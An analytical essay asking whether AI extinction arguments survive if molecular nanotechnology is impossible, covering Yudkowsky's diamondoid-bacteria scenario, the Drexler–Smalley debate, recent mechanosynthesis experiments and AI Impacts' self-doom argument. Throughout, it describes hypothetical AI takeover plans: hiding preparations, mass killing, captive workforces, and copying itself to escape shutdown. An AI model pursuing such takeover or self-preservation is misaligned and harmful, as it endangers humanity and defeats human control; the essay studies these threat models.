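# Would advanced AI still threaten human extinction if nanotechnology were impossible?

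## What did nanotechnology do in the argument that AI could kill everyone?

Some AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm, think AI could drive humanity extinct. The best-known account of how this could happen relies on nanotechnology. In it, a very capable AI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the air unnoticed, and then kill everyone at once. Nobody has built such machines, and people disagree about whether anyone could. Defenders of the wider argument say this hardly matters, because nanotechnology was only an example and an AI that could run its own mines, power plants, chip factories and robots would be just as dangerous. Whether they are right depends on what nanotechnology contributed to the account.

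The argument starts with a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than writing its goals by hand, so it may not end up with the goals they had in mind. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, argues that AI that can do science and engineering will probably far exceed human ability at both, which would give it a decisive advantage. It also argues that nobody is on track to know how to aim such an AI at intended goals, and that AIs with unintended goals tend to have subgoals like "control all resources". An AI could have such a subgoal without hating people, because energy, materials and computers help with almost any goal, and people currently hold all three.

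A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *The Problem* defines artificial superintelligence more broadly, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. An AI that met that definition would win any war it chose to fight, which leaves little to argue about. The narrower definition leaves open what a superintelligence could do in the physical world, which is the point in dispute here.

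Takeover and extinction are different outcomes, though discussions of AI risk often conflate them. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control that people cannot reverse, whether or not anyone dies. Both takeover and extinction would be existential catastrophes, a term that covers human extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Alexey Turchin, in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an AI could rule the world without robots by enslaving people rather than killing them. It could also kill everyone and itself without robots, but it would need machinery of its own to kill everyone and keep running afterwards.

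Molecular nanotechnology means machines that build things, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules precisely. The engineer Eric Drexler worked out what such machines might do in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). Living cells already contain something similar. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes algae as solar-powered factories a micron wide that can double in number in less than a day. It compares ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, to a general-purpose assembly line that takes instructions. Drexler's machines would work with stronger materials than protein and could build a much wider range of things. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, says that whoever had the technology could probably produce new weapons quickly,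 cheaply and in bulk from an extremely small manufacturing base.

### The scenario and the lower bound

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, set out the scenario within the second item of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which lists 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, will kill everyone. An AI gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to one of the many firms that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a first-stage nanofactory, which builds the real machinery, and the AI needs no human help from then on. Yudkowsky calls the products "diamondoid bacteria", microbe-sized machines that run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. They spread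 around the planet, perhaps by joining up into miniature rockets or jets that ride the jet stream, then enter people's bloodstreams, hide there and strike on a timer. He writes that losing to such an AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead within the same second.

Yudkowsky calls this nanotechnology scenario his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone. He means that a superintelligence could do at least this well, and that whatever it actually did would work as well or better. The broader claim he is defending does not mention nanotechnology. It is that a powerful enough mind with a moderately good channel to the outside world "will not find it difficult to bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". He uses nanotechnology as the example because other people had already analysed, in some detail,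 what it could physically achieve.

But the diamondoid bacteria set a lower bound on what an AI could do only if some arrangement of atoms could do what they are supposed to do. If none could, the broad claim loses its main worked example. The claim could still be true, but it would need support from some other method that would let an AI do as much.

Nanotechnology also appears further down the list, as a measure of difficulty. Yudkowsky argues that people must get alignment (giving an AI goals they would accept) right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI capable of killing everyone, because a failure leaves nobody to try again. Of his five examples of a system that dangerous, two are AIs smart enough to build a nanosystem, with or without permission. The others include an AI that builds something smarter than itself on hacked computers and an AI that can treat people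 as "manipulable machinery". Later, building nanotechnology is his standard example of a task for which a million failed practice attempts would be too expensive, so an AI that succeeds must have abilities that reach far beyond its training. Another engineering feat of similar difficulty would serve as well in these passages, so the impossibility of nanotechnology weakens them far less than it weakens the killing scenario.

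By 2025 the main argument no longer depended on nanotechnology. *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports the book's central claim that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. In the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that there is "no guarantee" that a superintelligence's first move would involve nanotechnology, and that their guess about it is not critical to the book. They think humanity would lose even if no such technology could give the AI an instant win. The takeover story in Part II deliberately leaves out any general ability to build with atomic precision.

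Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is still that a superintelligence could work out nanotechnology, and that it would most likely find some technology at least as powerful. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another page of the supplement, they say that the exact technologies in Chapter 9, where the takeover story ends, are speculative and that it is easier to predict how close a superintelligence would come to physical limits. Critics have not accepted even the weaker claim. Lawfare's review of the book lists whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. The weaker claim, as they word it, is also about humanity losing and a superintelligence winning control over the future. This describes takeover, and extinction would take a further step, which the nanotechnology scenario already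 included.

### Five jobs

Turchin identifies five things that nanotechnology supplies in the scenario: concealment, sudden killing, independence from people, fast construction and better computing.

In this argument, nanotechnology lets an AI prepare in secret, so nobody knows a conflict has begun until it is over. People would not notice proteins in a beaker or machines the size of bacteria. If the AI built conventional robots and factories instead, Turchin expects that people would see them and attack before it could finish.

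Sudden killing matters because survivors can fight back. In one scenario Yudkowsky and Soares describe, replicators drift through the open air until almost everyone has probably inhaled at least one, and then all of them release a little botulinum toxin at the same moment. A millionth of a gram is a lethal dose. A few people would survive, since Yudkowsky and Soares exclude anyone who has spent the past month on a submarine. An AI that needed everyone dead would still have to find those people, but they could hardly organise a defence in the meantime.

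In the argument, nanotechnology would let an AI survive without people. AI runs on chips in data centres that need electricity, and people keep all of it working. Turchin notes that an AI needs a constant supply of power and that humans do not. As long as it cannot replace human workers, anyone who can wreck the electrical grid can threaten it, and if it killed the workers, it would soon lose power. Machines that run on sunlight and air and build copies of themselves would remove this dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such machines as able to group together into larger structures, such as power plants.

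Fast construction leaves very little time for anything to go wrong for the AI, such as people finding out what is happening or rival AIs catching up. Turchin allows a few weeks for synthesising the DNA and a few days for the first machines to multiply. The replicators that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Drexler double in number every hour, so one would become nearly 17 million within a day if nothing slowed the doubling.

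Nanotechnology's last role in the argument is to provide better computing. Turchin supposes that it would give an AI more computing power than chips can, and so let the AI pull ahead of competitors that would otherwise soon match it. An AI that moved onto such hardware, with its own energy sources, would also no longer depend on a few data centres that people could bomb, sabotage or switch off. An AI would already have to be very clever to design the first nanobots, so Turchin avoids circularity by assuming that it is mildly superintelligent from the start. Nanotechnology therefore cannot explain how an AI becomes superintelligent, only how it might become much more so.

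The example was so powerful because one invention does all five jobs at once. Turchin can think of few alternatives that would do the same. One is a world where every household already owns a robot. The other is biotechnology that programs living organisms to carry out tasks, but he regards that as a variation on nanotechnology, and he does not think an AI could move its computations into living tissue. He also understands why so many people find the original story hard to believe, because they think nanotechnology and superintelligence are each unlikely and the combination is even less likely.

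### The redundancy argument

The defenders' reply, which amounts to saying that an AI has backups, goes like this:

1. To kill everyone and keep running afterwards, an AI must get certain jobs done.
2. Molecular nanotechnology is one way to do them.
3. Other ways exist.
4. So if molecular nanotechnology is impossible, little of the risk goes away.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which its supporters have tended to defend for one job at a time. *For FAI: Is "Molecular Nanotechnology" putting our best foot forward?*, an early LessWrong post (FAI stands for "friendly AI"), rates self-copying nanomachines as less probable than superhuman AI and argues that including them needlessly makes the case for worrying about AI less credible. It says a smarter-than-human AI could take control of the Earth by "less magical means", such as manipulating people, rigging elections, making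 friends and killing its enemies. These methods might let an AI take over, but an AI that governs through people would still need them to keep the electricity running, so killing everyone would destroy its own workforce.

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* addresses the job that political methods leave out, which is making AI independent of people. It proposes robotic factories that can copy themselves without any human intervention, treats them as obviously physically possible, and claims that they alone should be enough to replace human civilisation. If that is correct, AI does not need nanotechnology to become independent of people. But the factories would not necessarily do the other jobs that nanotechnology did in the argument. A factory is large and visible, and it needs ore and power. Even if physics allows a factory to copy itself, the copying might take a week or thirty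 years.

So the claim that "other ways exist" requires a substitute for every job that the AI cannot do without, and the AI must be able to use all the substitutes in the same plan. An engineered virus might kill a great many people, but the AI would still need something to run power stations afterwards. In Turchin's own replacement scenario, an AI takes power in one country through human puppets, spends perhaps a year building robots there, and then attacks the rest of the world with engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones. He concedes that the country is most vulnerable to foreign strikes while the robots are being built. He also thinks that the robotic economy would have to grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy, and that hiding it could be difficult. The robots that would make the AI independent of humans would therefore also make its plan harder to hide,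 a conflict that the nanotechnology version does not have.

Defenders of the argument do not have to find a full substitute for nanotechnology in all five jobs. An AI that people could not stop even with a year's warning would not need to hide, and one without serious rivals could act slowly. But defenders have to justify each exemption separately, and they may succeed for some jobs and not others.

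The step from the third premise to the conclusion is also weaker than it looks. The existence of other ways does not show that they are likely to succeed. Soares thinks AI disaster is disjunctive, meaning that any one of many paths would be enough, but that does not by itself establish how likely each path is. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay about the scenario, makes a related point with a story about a ship. Someone warns that a lone saboteur will sink the ship and, whenever people ask how, answers that he will blow up the boiler. If one man turns out to be unable to blow up the boiler, that is at least some evidence that the saboteur is less dangerous than the warning implied.

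Turchin calls one of the five jobs, independence, the core of any scenario in which an AI kills all humans and then runs the planet. Yudkowsky also included it in his broad claim, with the words "independent of human infrastructure". It may be the hardest of the five to replace, because in the original scenario a beaker of proteins removes the need for all the mines, power plants, chip factories, data centres, transport and repair work that keep AI running, nearly all of which still depend on people.

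## Is molecular nanotechnology impossible, and in what sense?

When people call molecular nanotechnology impossible, they can mean any of four things, and the scenario survives some of them better than others.

People who call molecular nanotechnology impossible may mean that it would violate the laws of physics, as a perpetual-motion machine would. No AI could then build such machines, and each of the five jobs would need another method. The claim can't be true of all microscopic machines that copy themselves, because bacteria do that already. It could still be true of particular designs, such as the dry, rigid ones that Drexler proposed.

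People who call molecular nanotechnology impossible may mean that physics allows the machines but no designer, not even a superintelligence, could ever work out how to make them. If that were true, an extinction scenario that depends on nanotechnology would fail, just as it would if physics ruled the machines out. But the claim is very hard to establish, because the failures of human chemists are only weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

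A more modest claim is that the machines are possible but would take decades of experiments to develop. An AI might then have them eventually, but it would lose the quick and secret start. It would need laboratories, supplies, and people or robots to do the experiments, and it would have to survive by some other means until those succeeded.

The last possibility is that such machines work only in the wet, protein-based form that living cells already use. An AI could still have microscopic machines that multiply unnoticed, so it would keep much of its ability to hide an attack and perhaps its ability to kill. It would lose parts made from materials stronger than protein, and probably the power plants and computers that were supposed to keep it running after the attack.

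### Drexler's factory and Smalley's fingers

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when the right ones happen to collide. Drexler proposed using machinery to bring them together instead, a process called mechanosynthesis. A positioning device would press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a workpiece until a bond formed, then pull away and repeat with the next molecule. The parts would be "diamondoid", which in this field means made of diamond or any similarly stiff solid with a dense network of strong bonds.

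The Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group of researchers, set out to build a factory of this kind. The group grew out of work that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle began in 2000. The factory would fit on a desk, take in natural gas or acetylene, and need electricity and cooling. The group lists four capabilities required to build it: making diamond by mechanosynthesis, assembling the finished parts under computer control, running millions of tiny assembly lines in parallel, and designing nanoscale machines in software. One proposed product, a medical robot about a micron across, could contain many billions of atoms.

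Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought this could not work. The subtitle of his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, says such robots will "never" arrive. He argued that a machine would have to control every atom near the reaction site to control a reaction, and that the "fingers" for doing so, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off. He objected only to assembly at very small distances. In an online message, Bishop (1997) quotes him as saying that mechanical assembly "almost certainly will work" above one nanometre, and that the problem is within the cubic nanometre around the reaction.

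*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents the four letters in which the two men debated the question. Drexler replied that his assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, neither had nor needed the fingers Smalley described. They would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to one another. Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes, but wrote that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. If Drexler had in mind an enzyme-like chemistry that worked without water, Smalley wanted to hear about it, because it had "eluded us for centuries".

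Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, as the liquid does in ordinary chemistry, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. With well-chosen ingredients, he expected millions of steps a second, as reliable as a computer's switches. Smalley still objected that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the reactions that would work reliably were likely to make "a very, very short list".

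Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since his designs didn't use any. But by the last letter, Smalley was making two other claims: that precise chemistry needs a liquid, and that few reactions will work by pushing molecules together. In a 2004 letter that appears in *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, from the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, Drexler wrote that no scientist he had heard of would endorse the first claim. Testing the second claim required experiments, and hardly anyone had done them. A 2006 review by the US National Research Council, quoted by the Nanofactory Collaboration, found no verifiable experimental results that would support a reliable prediction either way, and recommended research to produce them.

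The factory that Drexler defended in 2003 also differs from the diamondoid bacteria in Yudkowsky's scenario. Drexler had warned about replicating assemblers in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, but in the exchange with Smalley he said that his nanofactories contained "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". They would run on mains electricity and a supply of fuel gas, while the bacteria would have to find their own energy and carbon outdoors. Even if someone built the desktop factory, a free-living replicator would be a further step, though an AI that controlled the factory would be very well placed to attempt it.

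### What laboratories have built

The 2023 essay on diamondoid bacteria that prompted the ship story is mainly a review of how far this research had progressed. Its author, a computational physicist, found that the Nanofactory Collaboration had hoped to achieve massively parallel assembly by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030. Almost everyone involved worked on theory.

One of the theoretical papers illustrates the difficulty with simulations of tools meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leave it there. The physicist compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away, when the brick may come with it. In the simulations, a tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. According to a later paper, the germanium tool worked reliably, but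 the physicist doubted this. The tools could also stick to one another or pull hydrogen off their neighbours, which would be a problem in a factory with millions of them.

Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham, the only experimental team on the project, gave up on diamond after ten months. The diamond surface is so difficult to image that only one group appeared ever to have managed it, and without an image an experimenter can't tell whether an atom has landed. The team moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch, which was an achievement but did not involve placing any atoms.

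The physicist found plenty of nanoscience elsewhere, but most of it was slow or built on quite different principles. Chemists had made "nanocars" that roll across a surface at up to 300 nanometres an hour. At that speed, crossing a finger would take about eight years. A British team had made a molecular arm, driven by changes in acidity, that picks up a cargo molecule and sets it down somewhere else. Other researchers had folded DNA into small robots and used them against tumours in mice.

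The physicist concluded that research on diamond mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead" and that, at the current rate, molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away, if it ever came. AI would help, but perhaps less than people expect, because good simulations take days or weeks and somebody still has to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. Commenters objected that the pace of human research is weak evidence of how fast a superintelligence could work, and that an AI could wait weeks for simulations if nobody noticed. The physicist had limited the detailed forecast to the next decade or so and assumed no intelligence explosion, and had said that it is very hard to prove a technology won't work unless it breaks the laws of physics. The review therefore supports the claim that nanotechnology would take decades much more than it supports the stronger claims.

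The review also covers a very small effort. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued the time and equipment used in its focused work at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and about $0.8 million a year for the next three years. A failure on that budget doesn't show much about what is possible.

The field became active again in 2026. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface. Their co-authors include Freitas and Merkle. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* connects the company's experiments to more than two decades of theoretical work by the two men.

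The instrument is a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and measures the tiny current between them. Cowie and colleagues reversed this arrangement, using tall molecules on the flat surface as the tips and a flat silicon chip above them as the workpiece. Each molecule is also a tool that carries two carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom.

To place a pair, the team first knocks two hydrogen atoms off the chip, which leaves two reactive spots, and removes the iodine from the tool. It lines up the tool with the spots, sets the voltage to zero and brings the two surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre. The carbon bonds to the silicon and detaches from the tool when the surfaces separate. The team built an X out of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. It also made chains of four carbon atoms by adding new pairs to ones already in place.

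In these experiments, pushing two molecules together gave the right reaction in 327 of 351 attempts, in a vacuum with no water or enzyme, whereas Smalley expected it to mostly give the wrong one. The reactions were all closely related ways of attaching the same two atoms, so we still don't know whether the list of usable reactions is long. In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon without first preparing the spots. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often tore a silicon atom out of the surface instead. They then replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, and they used it to cut an L-shaped pattern about ten atoms in size. So chemists can get some reactions that fail at first to work by redesigning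 the tool, as Drexler had said they would.

These experiments are still a very long way from a nanofactory. Cowie and colleagues worked at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero, and even Blue and colleagues' warmer experiments were at 77 kelvin, or about −196 °C. If each step works 93% of the time and nobody corrects the mistakes, ten steps in a row will succeed about half the time, and a hundred less than once in a thousand tries. Blue and colleagues did manage to remove a stray atom and repair a pattern, so some errors can be fixed, but a robot with billions of atoms would require a great many repairs. The company also hopes to sell the technology, has filed patents and does not publish the underlying data, so confirmation from other laboratories would be very valuable. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) calls the result another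 step towards molecular assemblers, which seems about right.

Automation has also advanced. Techno-Science's *Esta IA constrói um material, molécula por molécula* describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that arranged 37 carbon monoxide molecules in a honeycomb on copper. It learned from its own attempts how best to push each one. This took about 900 operations over more than 25 hours, and a person still had to repair the microscope's tip occasionally. Each move took about a minute, so a single tool working at that rate would need about 1,900 years to place a billion atoms. Every serious proposal therefore depends on huge numbers of tools working at once.

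Some methods are much faster. According to Chip.pl's *Ja programuje gry, a oni samą materię. Spytacie pewnie, kto jest szczęśliwy?* (2026), researchers from MIT and Oak Ridge used a computer-controlled electron beam to make more than 40,000 defects in a crystal in about 40 minutes, at room temperature. But the beam only shifts columns of atoms within an existing crystal and doesn't build anything from loose parts. The team does not yet know how many other materials the method will work on.

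All this makes it harder to say that physics forbids machines from building things a few atoms at a time. It gives little reason to shorten the physicist's 60-year estimate, except that the estimate assumed research would continue at its 2023 rate, and that rate has clearly increased.

### Machines that live outdoors

A second critic argued in 2023 that "grey goo" is unlikely. Grey goo is an old name for microscopic machines that multiply out of control and consume the living world. The critic means machines that work on different principles from cells and outperform them, and examines their supposed advantages one at a time.

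Metal parts are a poor starting point for nanotechnology. In air or water, a machine that added aluminium atoms to a surface one by one would produce aluminium oxide, and a metal part a micron across would soon corrode. Materials are also scarce in the wild. A shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, even though they need far less of it than a machine made mostly of iron would.

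Doing without water causes different problems. Forces between surfaces are relatively much stronger at this scale, so dry parts would clump together. A vacuum inside the machine would be worse. Some gas would leak in whenever the machine took in material, and pumping it out would use too much energy for the machine to compete with ordinary life. Diamond seems to need that vacuum, since the ingredients for making it at low temperatures are reactive enough to destroy any enzyme. Diamond is also so stable that nobody knows how a machine with a diamond shell would open the shell to copy itself.

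The critic mainly objects to the rigid robot arm. At room temperature, molecules shake so violently that using such an arm would be like running a 3D printer while someone shook it hard. The catalysts that drive a cell's chemistry have to be floppy because they work by changing shape, and a floppy tool on the end of a rigid arm will not place things precisely. The machine would still need such catalysts to produce its energy and ingredients, and it would need ribosomes to make the catalysts. With all these parts, the machine would already be a cell and would have no use for the arm.

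I think that is a good argument against simple pictures of tiny factories, but it does rely on considering the fixes separately.

One commenter pointed out that a designer could change several things at once. For example, a machine that ran on electricity or mechanical force could draw its power through a vacuum wall without letting in fuel molecules. The 2026 experiments also show that a stiff molecular cage, quite unlike an enzyme, can put carbon where the experimenters want it. But the experiments required a high vacuum and extreme cold, roughly as the critic would have predicted.

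The critic's objections apply mainly to machines that must operate outdoors. Most of these objections would not apply to a desktop factory with a pump, refrigeration and an external power supply. Such a factory might still make better computers or new weapons for an AI, but it would not float undetected in the air or gather its own energy and materials, and someone would have to keep the electricity on. If dry nanotechnology works only under these conditions, it could help an AI that already had its own industry but could not replace that industry.

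The critic rejects Yudkowsky's view, as the critic understands it, that someone a little smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann could invent grey goo. If that were true, the critic argues, the critic would at least be able to see how. This is some evidence about slightly superhuman designers but very little about vastly superhuman ones, and the critic does not claim to have shown that no mind could ever design grey goo. The critic also accepts that a superintelligent AI might have other plausible ways to take over societies or kill most of humanity.

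### What algae prove

Microscopic machines that copy themselves are clearly possible, because nature is full of them. Some bacteria can double in number in 20 minutes when they have plenty of food. Yudkowsky thinks that much better machines are possible, and that evolution has been unable to reach them because small mutations seldom lead to strongly bonded designs. If so, the absence of diamond bacteria in nature is only weak evidence that an engineer couldn't make them.

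He has described living cells as held together by "static cling". The computational physicist objected that a protein's backbone consists of strong covalent bonds, like those in diamond, and that weaker forces mainly keep it folded. Diamond would survive heat that unfolds a protein, but enzymes work because they are flexible. Stronger materials than protein therefore exist, but the comparison with diamond doesn't settle whether anyone could make a better self-copying machine out of them.

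Yudkowsky also has an argument that does not depend on diamond. In an online discussion, he rejected engineered pandemics as a replacement for nanotechnology in his account because they would not give the AI its own manufacturing. He argued that algae could provide this if the AI could take them over and redesign them to build enough computing hardware for it to run on. He even said that one "well-directed algae cell" could rebuild after the world economy collapsed, but that existing robots run by a moderately intelligent AI could not.

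Algae prove that a microscopic self-copying machine can live and spread without human help, and larger organisms show that cells can also build big, complicated structures. These include brains, which think and are computers of a sort. The grey goo critic notes that brains use less energy than chips for many tasks.

Running an AI is a more specific requirement. Today's AI systems consist of enormous sets of numbers, and they need hardware that can store those numbers and do fast arithmetic with them. A brain develops its abilities by growing and learning, and no one knows how to load an existing AI into one. A superintelligence might find a way to do that, or to redesign itself for living tissue, but the existence of algae and animals doesn't show that it could. Turchin, as noted earlier, doubts it.

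The other option is for the algae to build something more like a chip, but Smalley's point about materials still applies here. Diatoms, a kind of alga, make their shells from silica, a compound of silicon and oxygen. Chips need very pure silicon crystals and metal wiring, and living things make neither. An AI might use algae to grow raw materials and dry nanotechnology to turn them into computers, but that plan requires the technology we assumed was impossible. Without dry nanotechnology or a way to run on living tissue, the AI would have to get its chips from factories.

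## When would killing people serve an AI's goals?

An AI that gets its chips from factories needs people or machines to run them. A list of ways to kill people therefore can't replace nanotechnology in the argument, although people often offer one. In the LessWrong thread where Yudkowsky proposed algae, *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, another commenter suggested that he talk less about the hardness of diamond and more about germs. An AI that could quickly improve viruses might release ten pandemics a month, which the commenter thought would convey the danger without going far beyond existing biology. Yudkowsky replied that pandemics are not a "locally valid substitute step" in his argument, because they would kill the people who keep the AI's computers on.

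This step is easy to overlook. A commenter in the discussion of *One does not simply replace the humans* compared two stories. In one, nanomachines that the AI runs on overrun the Earth. In the other, a dormant virus spreads to most of humanity and then kills everyone at once. The commenter found the virus story vague too, but noted that it skips the stage in which the AI has to set up a nation of its own. The virus story is flawed because it skips that stage.

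### Killing everyone today

In one essay, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, considers what would happen to an AI after everybody dropped dead within the same second, as Yudkowsky imagines. The group argues that in a world like the present one, the AI would probably doom itself too.

The argument begins with AI's dependence on electricity, which Turchin also stressed. AI Impacts adds that countless parts can break and somebody has to make the replacements. Losing power would hurt an AI sooner than the other problems in the essay, and the point is hard to dispute for present systems. On LessWrong, where the essay is titled *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI), even a critical commenter agreed that current AIs would be unlikely to survive killing their hosts.

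An AI would also need chips. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip that most AI runs on, lasts about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with only a few key companies at each step and the steps scattered around the world. But an AI that had secured its own electricity could run on existing chips for a while, and the same commenter suggests that an AI with enough automated industry might have years to learn how to repair and expand that industry.

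Much of the knowledge behind those chips exists only in the heads of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy. The commenter doubts that any such knowledge would be beyond a future AI that knew people had once had it and could see and handle objects at least as well as they could. That may well be right, but even on this view the AI would first need very good robots. AI Impacts adds that good robots would not be enough, since most people have fully capable hands and would still find these jobs hard to learn.

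AI Impacts concludes that an AI could not be confident of rebuilding its supply chain until it had tried. If it killed everyone first, its whole future would depend on skills it had never tested. It could test them beforehand, but people would notice an AI making semiconductors much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

The gamble's appeal depends on the AI's alternatives, which the essay doesn't discuss. It looks terrible for an AI that can safely wait, but one that expected its developers to shut it down next week might prefer poor odds to none. Even then, killing everyone would make little sense as a way to buy time, because the AI could instead copy itself elsewhere or make threats without losing its electricity supply.

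These arguments don't rule out Yudkowsky's scenario, because in it the AI becomes independent before anyone dies, as a LessWrong commenter correctly objected in response to the essay. Yudkowsky and AI Impacts agree that independence would have to come before the killing, but they disagree about how much work it would take. Yudkowsky's AI needs a beaker of proteins, while AI Impacts thinks it would need the whole semiconductor industry. Another reader said that an AI would obviously need people for some time, and that the interesting question is how long. The reader thought that answering it requires looking for every partial fix, as the AI would, and complained that AI Impacts had not tried.

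### AIs that might do it anyway

The essay assumes that the AI has long-term goals, which it must survive to pursue. An AI that did not care whether it survived would not have that reason to spare people. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize the world's resources, and so less reason to kill anybody. This is a good answer for an AI that wants resources, but a weaker one for an AI whose goal concerns people themselves. An AI that wanted to prevent some event forever might regard its goal as permanently achieved once nobody was left to cause the event, and so accept its own destruction. AI Impacts concedes that people sometimes commit murder-suicide, so intelligence doesn't rule it out.

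An AI could also kill everyone by mistake. One commenter on the essay calls this a "nuclear meltdown" as opposed to a nuclear war. The commenter imagines a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 program that ran on a language model and had instructions to destroy humanity. The successor plays the part of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences, and manages to seize a large share of the world's computers, communications and power. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to call the people who do it, but nobody answers and the phones no longer work.

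For this to happen, an AI would have to be capable enough to wreck civilisation yet overlook its own need for electricity. That would be a strange oversight, but AI systems that outperform people at narrow tasks do fail in ways that no person would. The commenter worries because such a system might arrive well before a competent one.

Some people might also want everyone dead and use an AI to kill them. The AI's survival would then matter only to the AI, if at all. The AI would be doing what its users asked, so solving the alignment problem wouldn't prevent this, and neither would proof that nanotechnology is impossible.

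To cause extinction, an AI that dies along with its victims must also kill everyone before its power fails, whereas an AI with its own industry could spend centuries looking for survivors on remote islands. Anyone still alive when the power fails would face hunger and disease but no further attack, and a few thousand survivors might be enough for humanity to recover. So it is easier to imagine a suicidal or careless AI killing billions of people than causing extinction.

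### Keeping a few people alive

A more careful AI might keep the workers it needed. In the thread on covalent bonds, a commenter gives an example they use with people who distrust nanotechnology but insist on a concrete story. The AI releases a disease and controls the supply of a drug that suppresses the disease without curing it. It gives the drug to a small workforce, selected in advance as unlikely to cause trouble. These workers maintain the AI's hardware and start building a new industrial base while everybody else dies. The commenter has tried this example on fewer than ten people and thinks they found it more convincing than nanotechnology.

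Another commenter in the thread supposes a version without a drug, in which the AI finds enough people willing to bargain with it, equips them to kill everyone else, and then builds its own industry, perhaps with their help. At the end, it kills them too if they pose any threat. In the discussion of the AI Impacts essay, the commenter who doubted that engineers' knowledge was beyond an AI expects that the cheapest and quickest path to self-sufficiency would involve keeping some people around, possibly for several generations.

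Keeping skilled people alive to work for the AI is the most serious exception to the suicide argument, because the AI no longer needs to replace every worker before it attacks. AI Impacts considered whether an AI could enslave or perfectly persuade the people with the right skills. It thought this would be much harder than winning over a small group of the AI's choosing, since the necessary people live all over the world and have different loyalties. The lifetime of the chips weakens this objection, because for the first few years the captives would mainly have to keep the power and cooling on, and chip-makers could come later.

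But the workers would need food, clean water, spare parts and the drug itself, and the economy that supplied these things would have just collapsed. Some workers might be willing to die to sabotage the AI because it had killed their families. A few saboteurs could do a great deal of damage if the workforce were small, but the AI would have to feed and guard many more people if it were large. The whole idea depends on how many workers the AI would need, and the commenter gives no estimate.

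A captive workforce would let an AI kill most people while it still depended on human labor. To kill the remaining workers as well, it would still need to build an automated replacement for them first.

### Before and after independence

*The AI apocalypse myth*, another LessWrong post, makes the suicide argument more confidently. It claims that AIs and people live in symbiosis, so only a suicidal AI would exterminate humanity, and that AI would have to fight all the AIs that preferred to exist. Commenters answered that dependence can end. Uber, for example, tried to develop driverless cars even though it needed human drivers to make money. One commenter asked what would happen if automating the supply chain took 30 years, since the AIs would no longer need people after that. They would also have much less reason to restrain one another. The poster agreed that AIs would eventually stop needing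 people, but compared them to children who grow up and do not then murder their parents, so the remaining disagreement is about what the AIs would want.

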